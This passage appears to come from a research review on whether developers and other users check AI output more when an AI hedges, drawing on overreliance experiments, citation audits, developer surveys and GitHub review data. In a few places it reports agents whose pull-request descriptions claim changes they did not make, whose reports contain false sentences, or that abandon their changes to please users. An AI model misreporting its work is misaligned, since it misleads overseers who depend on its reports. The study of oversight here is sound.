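A developer can notice a hedge and believe it, but still skip the check because it would take too long. The suggested test of the retry timer takes a few minutes with an existing test bank, but could take an afternoon without one. The time needed for checking may therefore explain some of the behaviour that looks like carelessness or warning fatigue.

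### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth making when

chance of an error × chance that the check finds it × loss avoided > cost of the check

Suppose the developer takes 15 minutes to check a change and finds 70% of the faults. A fault she misses takes 120 minutes longer to deal with later than it would now. With the sharp flag described earlier, 57% of flagged changes are faulty, so each check saves 0.57 × 0.7 × 120, or about 48 minutes on average, well over the 15 minutes it takes. With the weak flag, only 13% of flagged changes are faulty and a check saves about 11 minutes, less than it takes, so ignoring the weak flag can be reasonable.

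In this example, a check should save more time than it takes when the chance of a fault is above 15 / (0.7 × 120), or about 18%. A flag should change what she does only if the flagged changes are above this threshold and the unflagged ones are below it. With the weak flag, that happens only if a check takes between about 6 and 11 minutes. If checks are quicker than that, she should check every change, and if they are slower, she should check none. With the sharp flag, the range is about 4 to 48 minutes.

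If the first check finds nothing, a second may still be worthwhile. A change with the sharp flag that passes the first check still has a 29% chance of being faulty. A second check that finds 70% of the remaining faults would save about 24 minutes. In practice it would probably find fewer, because a fault that escaped one check is often hard to see.

The answer also depends on whose losses count. If a missed fault charges customers twice, dealing with it might take 20 hours, so checking would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault was above 1.8%, even without a flag. But support staff and customers may bear most of that loss, while she spends the 15 minutes checking. If she counts only her own time, she may skip checks that her employer would want.

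### Easier explanations and higher rewards

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people accept fewer wrong answers when checking is easier or being right pays more. Across five experiments, 731 people had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI, whose accuracy was usually 80%, suggested an exit. Some people saw only the suggestion, while others also saw a path to that exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

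In the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, people who saw the path highlighted accepted fewer wrong suggestions. In mazes 10 squares wide, highlighting the path made no detectable difference, probably because people could solve those mazes almost as easily without it. The researchers expected highlighting to help in mazes 25 squares wide, but found no clear effect there either.

They then made the path harder to follow by writing it beside the maze as a list of steps ("left, up, right"). People accepted more wrong suggestions than with the highlighted path, and about as many as with no explanation. In another version, the highlighted path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion.

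A highlighted path makes checking quicker, but it also makes errors easier to see, so people may have caught more errors for the same effort, without deciding to check more. The fourth experiment gives better evidence that people decided to check more, because it changed the reward but kept the same kind of maze. Its 114 participants earned 1 cent for each correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the reward was higher.

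The low reward gave people almost no reason to check. If the AI was wrong about a fifth of the time, even a perfect check earned only about 0.2 cents on average at the low reward, compared with 10 cents at the high one. The base pay was about 20 cents a minute, so the low reward justified less than a second of checking and the high one about half a minute. Many experiments on overreliance pay people the same whether they are right or wrong, so these experiments may overstate how often people would accept wrong output when being right matters to them.

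Vasconcelos and colleagues think the effort of checking also explains why AI explanations often fail to reduce overreliance. For example, following an argument for the answer to a law school test question can take as much effort as answering the question. An agent's summary may have the same problem if reading a page about a 14-file change takes nearly as long as reading the code. The summary is also less likely to expose an error than the paths in the mazes, which always went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

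These experiments are good evidence that people catch more errors when checking is easy. But none of them included expressions of doubt, so they don't test whether easier checking makes people more likely to check the work when an AI hedges.

### Thinking before seeing the advice

Designers can also make it harder to accept advice without thinking. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that tasted similar but had fewer. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time suggested replacements and explained them.

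Some people saw the advice at once. Others had to make their own choice before seeing it, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. These three designs were meant to make people think first, and the table combines them.

| Measure | No AI | Advice at once | Think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| The same, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
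| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Trusted the AI's suggestions (1 to 5) | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Wanted to use the system often (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Found the system complex (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

The think-first designs cut overreliance, but people were no more accurate overall, so they must have done worse when the AI was right. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that their accuracy on those questions fell from about 72% to 67%. Since the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, this loss cancelled most of the gain on questions where the AI was wrong. On those questions, people with any kind of AI advice still did much worse than people without it.

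One version of the immediate advice added a line stating the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure. This did not significantly change people's performance compared with the explanation alone. The experiment split its participants among several designs, so it could have missed a modest effect.

On average, people rated the think-first designs as significantly more complex, but the differences in trust and in wanting to use the system could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by need for cognition, which measures how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, the think-first designs raised the share of entirely correct replacements from 2% to 11% among people with a high need for cognition, but these people also trusted and liked the designs significantly less. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to about 6%, which could be due to chance.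 Both groups improved by similar amounts at the easier task of choosing which ingredient to remove.

The developer could write down what she suspects is causing the duplicate charges before she reads the agent's diagnosis. This might take only a minute if she knows the payment code, but she would have to do it for good changes as well as bad ones. It is probably a better use of time for a few risky changes than for every handover.

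### How often people open sources

The links in a research agent's report make its sources quick to open, but checking a claim takes longer because the reader still has to find the relevant passage and decide whether it supports the claim.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured how sources affect people's decisions. They gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions along with answers from a fictional AI. Half the answers were wrong. Some answers included an explanation, some had three links to sources, and some had both. The researchers asked people not to search the web themselves.

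| Form of answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

Discrimination is negative in the first two rows because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers often seemed more plausible. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources alone increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones.

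People clicked a source for only about 26% of the answers that included sources, and 189 of the 308 people never clicked one. They were right 60.1% of the time when they clicked and 49.2% when they didn't, but clicking raised the average time per question from 1.08 to 2.11 minutes. If clicking caused the whole difference in accuracy, each additional right answer took about nine minutes of extra work. Everyone received the same pay, so participants earned nothing extra for that work. People who click may also be more careful in other ways, in which case clicking helped less than these figures suggest.

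When the AI's answer was wrong, people got the question right only 37.0% of the time if they opened a source, compared with 24.2% if they didn't. The sources were real and mostly accurate, so bad links weren't the main reason for the low success rate. People may have skimmed the page or missed the passage that mattered. Under the cost-benefit rule, opening a link took little effort but was also unlikely to reveal the error.

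Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves, so people could have spotted the error without clicking anything. One said that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still agreed with 69.7% of the answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of the other wrong answers. The contradictions arose on only three questions, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap.

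People using real systems also seldom open references. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 undergraduates used the July 2025 versions of nine AI systems, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The rates at which they hovered over references or clicked them were below 25% on every system, and highest on ChatGPT, at about 22% and 12% respectively. The students' task was to judge whether the answers were accurate, so they had an explicit reason to check the references. Most satisfaction ratings were nevertheless above 4 out of 5.

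These rates are imprecise because there were only 12 students, and they may understate how careful the students were. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer, so if the 12% is a share of references, the students opened about one per answer. That could be enough for a simple question.

### Why an unopened citation can raise trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask a chatbot any questions they liked. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some people got relevant citations, while others got links taken at random from other people's questions. Even random citations raised people's trust, though less than relevant ones did.

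People checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and even hovering over a citation to see its web address counted as a check. People who checked trusted the answer less. When they had looked at the addresses of random citations, they trusted the answer about as much as one without citations. Random citations therefore seem to raise trust only when people don't check them, although people who were already suspicious may have been more likely to check.

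*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) describes a larger experiment in which people from a representative sample of 4,927 American adults saw AI-generated search answers. Reference links raised trust about as much when they were broken or invented as when they were valid.

One reason may be that people apply a habit that works well with human writers. A person who cites a source usually had to find it, and risks embarrassment if a reader checks it and it says something else. This makes a citation reasonable evidence even for readers who never open it. But a language model can produce a plausible link without finding any evidence. Ding and colleagues also draw on the philosopher Annette Baier, who linked trust to a willingness to stop monitoring someone. On their account, a link reassures people by giving them the chance to monitor the system, even if they don't take it.

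A link can make checking easier while making it seem less necessary. In Li and Aral's experiment, the added ease appears to have mattered more, because people clicked more and spent longer on answers with references. When coloured highlighting showed how certain the AI was, people trusted the answers less, clicked less and spent less time on them. This fits the view that an AI's stated doubt can make people less likely to accept its answers without leading them to check.

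### What a reader would find in a research report

Opening the links would often have been worthwhile, according to *DeepTRACE*, an audit by Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2025). They put 303 questions to AI search engines and research agents, using versions available by August 2025. They split each answer into statements and had GPT-5 judge whether the listed sources supported them. In the table, which covers the five research agents, an unsupported statement is one that addresses the question but that no listed source supports.

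| Research agent | Statements per report | Unsupported statements | Citations that support their statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 142 | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini | 24 | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| You.com | 53 | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot | 37 | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity | 30 | 97.5% | 58.0% |

An unsupported statement may still be true. Ratings from the model that judged support correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.62), and about 15% of the source pages couldn't be read, so the audit probably missed some support. The paper's text also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%, not 50.3%. Perplexity's figures are hard to reconcile, because if more than half of its citations were good, more than 2.5% of its relevant statements should have support. These problems make the differences between agents more informative than the exact percentages, and later versions of the agents may do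 better.

Even the best of these agents produced reports that few people would check in full. GPT-5 averaged 1.4 citations per statement, or about 200 per report. Opening them all would take more than three hours at one minute each. A reader could instead open the citations for the few claims that matter most to her decision.

She could also check a random sample of citations to judge the report as a whole. If 21% of the citations are bad, ten picked at random have about a 90% chance of including at least one bad one. If only 2% are bad, the chance is about 18%. Ten minutes of checking would help her decide how much to rely on the report, though it wouldn't find most of the errors.

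An agent can give a bad citation for a claim that its material supports. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors through three open-source research systems in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* In each system, several agents pass information to one another. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the main agent, which assembles the report. About 31% of that agent's errors were claims that its material didn't support. In the rest, the material supported the claim, but the agent had lost a citation, given an incomplete one or relied on notes that had none. A reader who finds a bad citation may therefore need to search for other evidence, which takes longer than clicking a link.

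Their results also suggest a way to make checking easier. AI-Q's verbatim extracts from single documents had errors 3.8% of the time, compared with 62.0% for its summaries of several documents. The researchers told the main agent not to use uncited information and gave it original extracts instead of rewritten notes. With these two changes, the share of claims supported by their citations rose 5%, and the reports did not get worse. If the system also showed the extract beside the claim, the reader could compare the two without opening a page, though Hirsch and colleagues did not test how readers would respond.

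### Tests, small changes and runnable examples

The maze experiments suggest that people might check more of an agent's code if the agent made faults easier to see. The table applies the cost-benefit rule to several ways of checking the payment change, again assuming that a missed fault wastes 120 minutes. The times and success rates are invented.

| Check | Cost | Chance of finding the fault | Worth it if the chance of a fault is above |
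|---|---|---|---|
| Read the full 14-file change | 15 minutes | 70% | 18% |
| Read a small change to the retry code alone | 4 minutes | 70% | 5% |
| Run an existing test | 2 minutes | 50% | 3% |
| Run a test that shares the agent's mistaken assumption | 2 minutes | 5% | 33% |
| Reproduce the double charge by hand | 60 minutes | 90% | 56% |
| Run an example that reproduces it | 3 minutes | 90% | 3% |

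A quick test can be worth running even if it misses half of the faults. Even with the sharp flag, 4.5% of unflagged changes are faulty. That is enough to justify a two-minute test on every change, so the developer doesn't need a hedge to decide when to run it. But if the test shares the code's wrong assumption that the bank always replies within 30 seconds, it will pass even if the shop charges customers twice after slower replies.

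A small change takes less time to read, and a hedge about it refers to fewer lines. If the agent hands over the retry code separately from the renamed functions and updated comments, the developer can check the part the agent doubts without reading the rest. But splitting the work gives her more handovers to deal with, and she may miss a fault that appears only when two of the changes run together.

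A runnable example can make an agent's fix easier to check. The agent could supply a script that delays the test bank's reply and then counts the charges. The developer would run it on the old code, see two charges, and then run it on the new code to see whether there is still more than one. The agent does the slow work of setting up the test, but she sees the result for herself. If the duplicate charges have another cause, though, the script won't reveal it.

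The experiments on mazes, meals and citations didn't involve code, so they can't show how much more often developers would check if they had such examples. But they suggest that an agent should spend some of its time making its work easier to check, especially where it is uncertain.

### Do people really weigh the costs?

An obvious objection is that people reading a summary don't multiply probabilities, and they rarely know them anyway.

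Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh costs and benefits without being aware of it. Their fifth experiment, with 76 people, tried to measure how much an explanation was worth to them. Participants repeatedly chose between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer credits for solving one with an explanation as well. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium-sized mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than a written one. In the medium-sized mazes, 19 credits were worth about 2 cents.

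People therefore put a higher value on explanations that saved them more effort. Together with the effect of the 50-cent reward, this is fair evidence that effort and reward influence what people do, but it doesn't show that people weigh them accurately. The theory can also fit many results after the fact, since researchers can explain almost any failure to check by saying that the effort must have seemed too great. Measuring the value of explanations separately helps, but the experiment measured it in different people from those whose errors it was meant to explain.

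Other results look more like habit. In the experiment with sources, 189 of the 308 people never clicked, 45 clicked every time they could, and only 74 clicked for some answers but not others. Clicks were about as common on right answers as on wrong ones. Buçinca and colleagues likewise suggest that people form a general impression of an AI's competence and seldom examine each piece of advice. A fixed habit can be sensible when every check takes about the same effort and nothing indicates which answers are doubtful. It becomes a problem when an agent gives useful signals, because a person with a fixed habit won't use them.

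In the alarm experiment, most people matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability, which is stronger evidence against the idea that people accurately calculate whether a check is worth the time. For the developer, checking a change with the sharp flag takes 15 minutes and saves 48 on average, so she should check every one. If she instead matched her checking rate to the flag's reliability, she would check only 57% of them and lose an average of about 33 minutes on each one she skipped.

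She can avoid some of these mistakes by doing the calculation once and setting a policy, instead of judging each hedge separately. For instance, she might run the integration tests on every payment change and read the code whenever the agent names a specific doubt about it. She could revise the policy if the hedges turned out to be wrong too often.

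## What developers and other users do in real work

Most people in the experiments described so far knew they were in a study, and few had anything at stake. Records of everyday use avoid these problems, but the hedges in them were not randomly assigned. Surveys rely on what people say they do.

### Replies to uncertain answers

Biswas and Lin analysed the largest record of how people respond to hedges in everyday use. It contains 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message, from conversations up to October 2025 that users had shared publicly or donated. In about three quarters of the pairs, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation. A language model sorted these replies into acceptances, requests for support (such as "What is your source?") and objections. Requests and objections together made up 28.7% of the replies.

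When an answer contained uncertain wording, requests for support were 1.10 times as common relative to acceptances, and objections were 1.04 times as common. These differences are small: if users normally made 20 requests for every 100 acceptances, they would make 22 when an answer contained uncertain wording. The association was stronger for answers that suggested checking or confirming something, with ratios of 1.23 for requests and 1.24 for objections.

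Conversations that began with a request for technical help are the closest to the developer's situation. In these, users made slightly more requests (1.08) and raised fewer objections (0.86) when the AI's wording was uncertain. They may object less because "the retry timer might be the cause" is a weaker claim than "the retry timer is the cause", so they have less to dispute.

These ratios are correlations, so they don't show that the hedges changed what users did. Biswas and Lin adjusted for the topic of the conversation, the length of the answer and the model that wrote it, but not for how hard the question was. A hard question could lead a chatbot to hedge and the user to ask for more support. Sceptical users could also contribute to the correlation, because their repeated questions may push a chatbot into hedging and they may then question the next answer too. Scepticism was concentrated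 in some conversations. Among those with at least five relevant exchanges, users in the top tenth questioned or disputed about 71% of the answers or more.

The logs could also understate the effect of hedges, because they miss checking done outside the chat. A user who looked up a hedged answer, found it wrong and came back with a correction would be counted only as objecting. Biswas and Lin left out answers that got no reply, so someone who read a hedge and left to search elsewhere isn't in the data. They also detected uncertainty from lists of phrases, which can't separate a serious warning from a routine "might". On one platform, Grok, 62% of answers contained such phrases.

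### What reviewers say about unresolved doubt

Reviewers of AI-written code say they respond to doubt much more strongly than the chat users did. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, 78% of whom had reviewed at least ten changes written mainly by AI. They asked what reviewers typically do when one part of a change is probably fine but can't be verified in time. Each person answered once for human-written changes and once for AI-written ones.

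| Typical response | Human-written change | AI-written change |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for specific evidence before approving | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| Approve and record the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Block approval until someone resolves the uncertainty | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Ask another reviewer | 11.0% | 16.5% |
| It varies | about 5% | about 5% |

A developer who reads "I'm not certain about the retry timer" and has no time to test it is in a similar position. If she behaved as these reviewers say they do, she would seldom merge the change with a note about the doubt. But blocking the change doesn't ensure that anyone checks it. Someone may investigate the timer the next day, or the change may sit untouched until the developer closes it.

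Reviewers probably requested less evidence for AI-written code because it was less clear who could supply it. They were also less likely to say they would ask for clarification about complicated logic when AI had written it (50.0%, compared with 70.9% for human-written code). One complained that AI-generated code has "no author intent to appeal to". The person who prompted the agent may not know why it chose a 30-second wait, and reviewers would have to verify the agent's own explanation too.

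The reviewers also reported different standards of evidence for human-written and AI-written changes. For human-written changes, 41.0% said tests of the risky behaviour most often satisfied them, and 28.5% said they had to be able to reason through the critical cases themselves. For AI-written changes, the figures were 23.8% and 55.2%. Only 8.8% said the explanation was enough for an AI-written change. Such reviewers would probably give little weight to an agent's assurance that its work is sound, but they might still use its caveats to decide which cases to think through.

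People may not behave this differently in practice. Asking about human and AI authors side by side may have encouraged people to report a contrast. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code changes labelled as written by a person or by AI. The label had no clear effect on their decisions, but developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was more complex. Rahman and colleagues also cite a smaller experiment, in which 28 students did more of some kinds of checking when they knew a language model had written the code. Neither experiment tested hedges, and people who ignore a label might still respond when an AI expresses a specific doubt.

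The survey also over-represents people who review code, because Rahman and colleagues sent some of their invitations to developers who had posted review comments in projects that receive agent-written changes. Developers who merge an agent's work without comment were less likely to be invited.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Developers who say they carefully review an agent's code often approve the actions it takes while writing that code without checking them closely. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers, and 105 said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents generated. Of these 105, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could easily be due to chance.

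Developers were most likely to approve internet access and connections to outside tools this way (36%) and least likely to approve reading passwords or other sensitive files (21%). Some of these approvals may be reasonable, but developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported giving them more often than other developers for six of the seven types of action. Developers who knew of security incidents were also no more careful than others.

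Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of code changes) less often approved destructive commands, changes to production settings or access to sensitive data without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Another possible explanation is that careful people both inspect diffs and review risky actions closely.

Half the developers also agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents generate. Hedges from the agent could help these developers choose which code to read. But 57% already found it very or extremely demanding to deal with uncertainty about whether an agent's output was correct and complete, so an agent that hedged more often might only add to the strain.

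### When developers want an agent to stop

Wu and colleagues also asked developers when an agent should pause and check in. Developers most wanted a pause before changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code (65%), and 57% wanted one when instructions were ambiguous. A fixed rule can trigger a pause before changes to critical code, but pausing over ambiguous instructions requires the agent to detect its own uncertainty about what the developer wants.

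Developers' preferences partly reflected the problems they had had with agents. Of those who had stepped in because an agent misunderstood a task, 66% wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous, compared with 40% of the others. Those who had stepped in because an agent changed more than they had asked for were more likely to want agents to pause before departing from a plan (59% compared with 34%).

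Developers seem to worry more about misunderstandings than about dangerous commands. The most common reason for stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), while 34% had stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. This is mildly encouraging for agents that express doubt, since models in the puzzle experiment became more uncertain when instructions were vaguer.

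People in this survey most often wanted a required approval or warning before risky actions (63%), but in Anthropic's tester study, few people stopped a dangerous command when such a prompt appeared.

### Developers under observation

Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Tools*, recorded 19 Microsoft employees using an agent in the Cursor code editor to work on 33 open problems in software projects the employees had contributed to before. The developers followed the agent's work live for 95% of the replies in which it changed code. Afterwards, they read the diff for 67% of those replies and the agent's written explanation for 31%.

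If these rates carried over, developers would miss a hedge in the explanation after about two thirds of code changes. They would be about twice as likely to see a mark beside the doubtful line, like the highlighting in the code-completion experiments. The three developers who had used Cursor before read explanations even less often, after 18% of code changes compared with 35% for the rest. Three people are too few to show that experience caused the difference.

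Several developers complained that the explanations were too long. One missed a link to documentation they wanted because it was buried in a long reply, and searched the web for it instead. Readers could easily miss a caveat at the end of a page-long summary for the same reason.

The agent rarely seemed to doubt itself, and this made some developers trust it less. One wrote that it "never stopped thinking it knew how to solve the problem". Another lost confidence because the agent would undo a change as soon as they said the change was wrong. A developer who has seen this may give little weight to doubts the agent expresses only after they object, since it could be agreeing to please them.

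Despite their distrust, developers rejected only 10% of the code changes and usually asked the agent to refine them. They ran tests, debugged or examined logs themselves on 21 of the 33 problems. This seems to fit the first view, in which doubt leads to checking, better than the third. But the doubt was mostly the developers' own, and they were thinking aloud while a researcher watched.

The study also predates agents that work alone for long periods. The developers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in early 2025 and could follow most of its steps on screen. Someone who returns after half an hour to a 14-file change has not seen the agent's steps and may rely more on its summary.

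### What project records show

Software projects on the code-hosting site GitHub keep a public record of some of this checking. A developer or an agent can propose a change as a pull request, which other people can discuss before someone merges it into the project. The research data set AIDev contains more than 932,000 pull requests, each labeled as agent-written or human-written.

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written changes from more popular projects and found that 61.4% had no recorded review. Another 22.7% were reviewed only by other AI agents, and people visibly took part in reviewing only 15.9%. This seems to contradict the survey by Rahman and colleagues, in which many reviewers said they would hold back an AI-written change over a single doubtful part.

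However, much of the difference seems to come from the projects. Duma and colleagues also compared agent-written and human-written pull requests in projects that had both.

| In the same projects | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Had any recorded review | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| Had visible human participation | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Human comments that gave an AI agent instructions | 25.9% | 1.6% |

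People took part about equally often whether an agent or a person had written the change. By subtraction, about 74% of the agent-written pull requests in the remaining projects had no recorded review. Those may be projects where one person works alone and reviews few changes of any kind. If so, the 61.4% reflects how such projects work more than how people treat AI.

People did participate differently when agents wrote the changes, with a quarter of the human comments being instructions, such as telling an agent to fix a formatting error. The remaining comments aren't all evidence of checking either, because Duma and colleagues grouped short approvals with detailed criticism. People may still go through more rounds of review for AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which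 people went through 11.8% more rounds when AI had written the code.

Someone may also have carefully read a pull request that has no recorded review. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same 33,596 pull requests, reports that those from OpenAI's Codex were merged or closed in a median of 0.02 hours, or little more than a minute. Nobody could properly review a substantial change in that time. But the developer may have read the code and run the tests before the pull request existed, which GitHub would not record. Since Codex wrote most of these pull requests, many of the apparently unreviewed changes could have been checked this way, or developers could have merged them without looking.

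Review habits have also changed quickly. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tracked merged pull requests. In mid-2025, more than half of those written by agents had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the rate for human-written pull requests, about 14%. If warning fatigue were the main influence on reviewers, the share should have risen.

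Yet Agarwal and colleagues cite a study by Yu and colleagues that found the opposite among individual reviewers, who approved more and commented less over time. Both findings could be right, since projects may have started requiring a person to review each change while reviewers grew less attentive.

Whether agent-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones also depends on who counts as a reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues found that the developer who had run the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of the agent-written changes. The comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. Agent-written changes get more independent review if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if she counts as the author. Her response to the agent's hedges matters most because she receives the agent's handover, but it is also the response that project records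 capture worst.

### Descriptions that don't match the code

None of these repository studies measured hedges or caveats. Watanabe and colleagues came closest, by counting headings, lists, code blocks, emojis and polite phrases in each pull request description. Codex used the most headings and lists, and people merged 82.6% of its pull requests, compared with 43.0% for GitHub Copilot. But the agents also differed in the size of their changes and the projects they worked on, so layout may explain little of the difference in merge rates.

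A mismatch between a description and the code gives people a different reason for doubt. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, scored 23,247 pull requests on whether the description suited the size of the change, the types of file it touched and the kind of task. They found a strong mismatch in 406, or 1.7%. The automatic score missed about 45% of the mismatches in a hand-labelled sample. It also covers much more glaring problems than the false sentences that Yang and colleagues found in over a third of agents' reports. In the mismatches that Gong and colleagues classified by hand, the most common problem was that the description included changes the agent hadn't made.

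People merged 28.3% of the mismatched pull requests and 80.0% of the others. The mismatched ones also received fewer visible reviews (an average of 0.42 each, compared with 0.74) and fewer comments (0.37, compared with 0.64). This fits the third view, which predicts that people who have a reason for doubt will accept less of the work but won't check it more.

GitHub Copilot complicates this interpretation, because it wrote 234 of the 406 mismatched pull requests and people merged only eight of those. Some of the mismatched descriptions in the study were placeholders for work that an agent had barely started, and a reviewer can close an empty pull request without being suspicious of it. According to the published counts, people merged about 62% of the other four agents' mismatched pull requests and 82% of the rest. This gap is still substantial, but much smaller than the gap with Copilot included.

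Noticing a mismatch can also be a form of checking. An agent might write in a pull request that it "added a test for slow bank replies." A developer who reads the diff, finds no test and closes the pull request has checked that claim. If she leaves no comment, the project's records will show a rejection but no review.

### The missing trial

No published trial seems to have randomly varied the caveats in a coding agent's handover and measured how closely developers reviewed the work. The closest study, *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), concerns AI explanations in code review and includes trust ratings and decisions to accept or reject. Its participants did not own the code and faced no consequences for accepting a bad recommendation.

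Without such a trial, nobody can say how much more a developer checks because an agent expressed doubt. Comparing everyday handovers with and without caveats wouldn't measure this effect, because agents may add caveats to harder or worse work. In the file-review tests by Smyth and colleagues, agents missed more of the defects in the reviews where they admitted a gap. Developers might therefore spend longer on work with caveats, and reject more of it, even if they never read the caveats.

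A company that runs a coding agent could do the trial without hiding any caveats from users. It could show the agent's caveats at the top of the summary in a random half of handovers and leave them in their usual place in the rest. It could record whether the developer opened the file the caveat was about or ran a test before merging. This would measure the effect of making a caveat prominent, but not the effect of including one at all.

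Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose developers normally open the doubtful file after 50% of handovers, and a prominent caveat raises this to 55%. By the usual formula, researchers would need about 1,600 handovers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a fall in merged faults from 2% to 1.5% of handovers would take about 11,000 in each group, and researchers would also have to find the faults. Both numbers would be higher if many of the handovers came from the same developers. A university laboratory would struggle to collect that many handovers, but Anthropic classified 500,000 turns of Claude Code for a single study.
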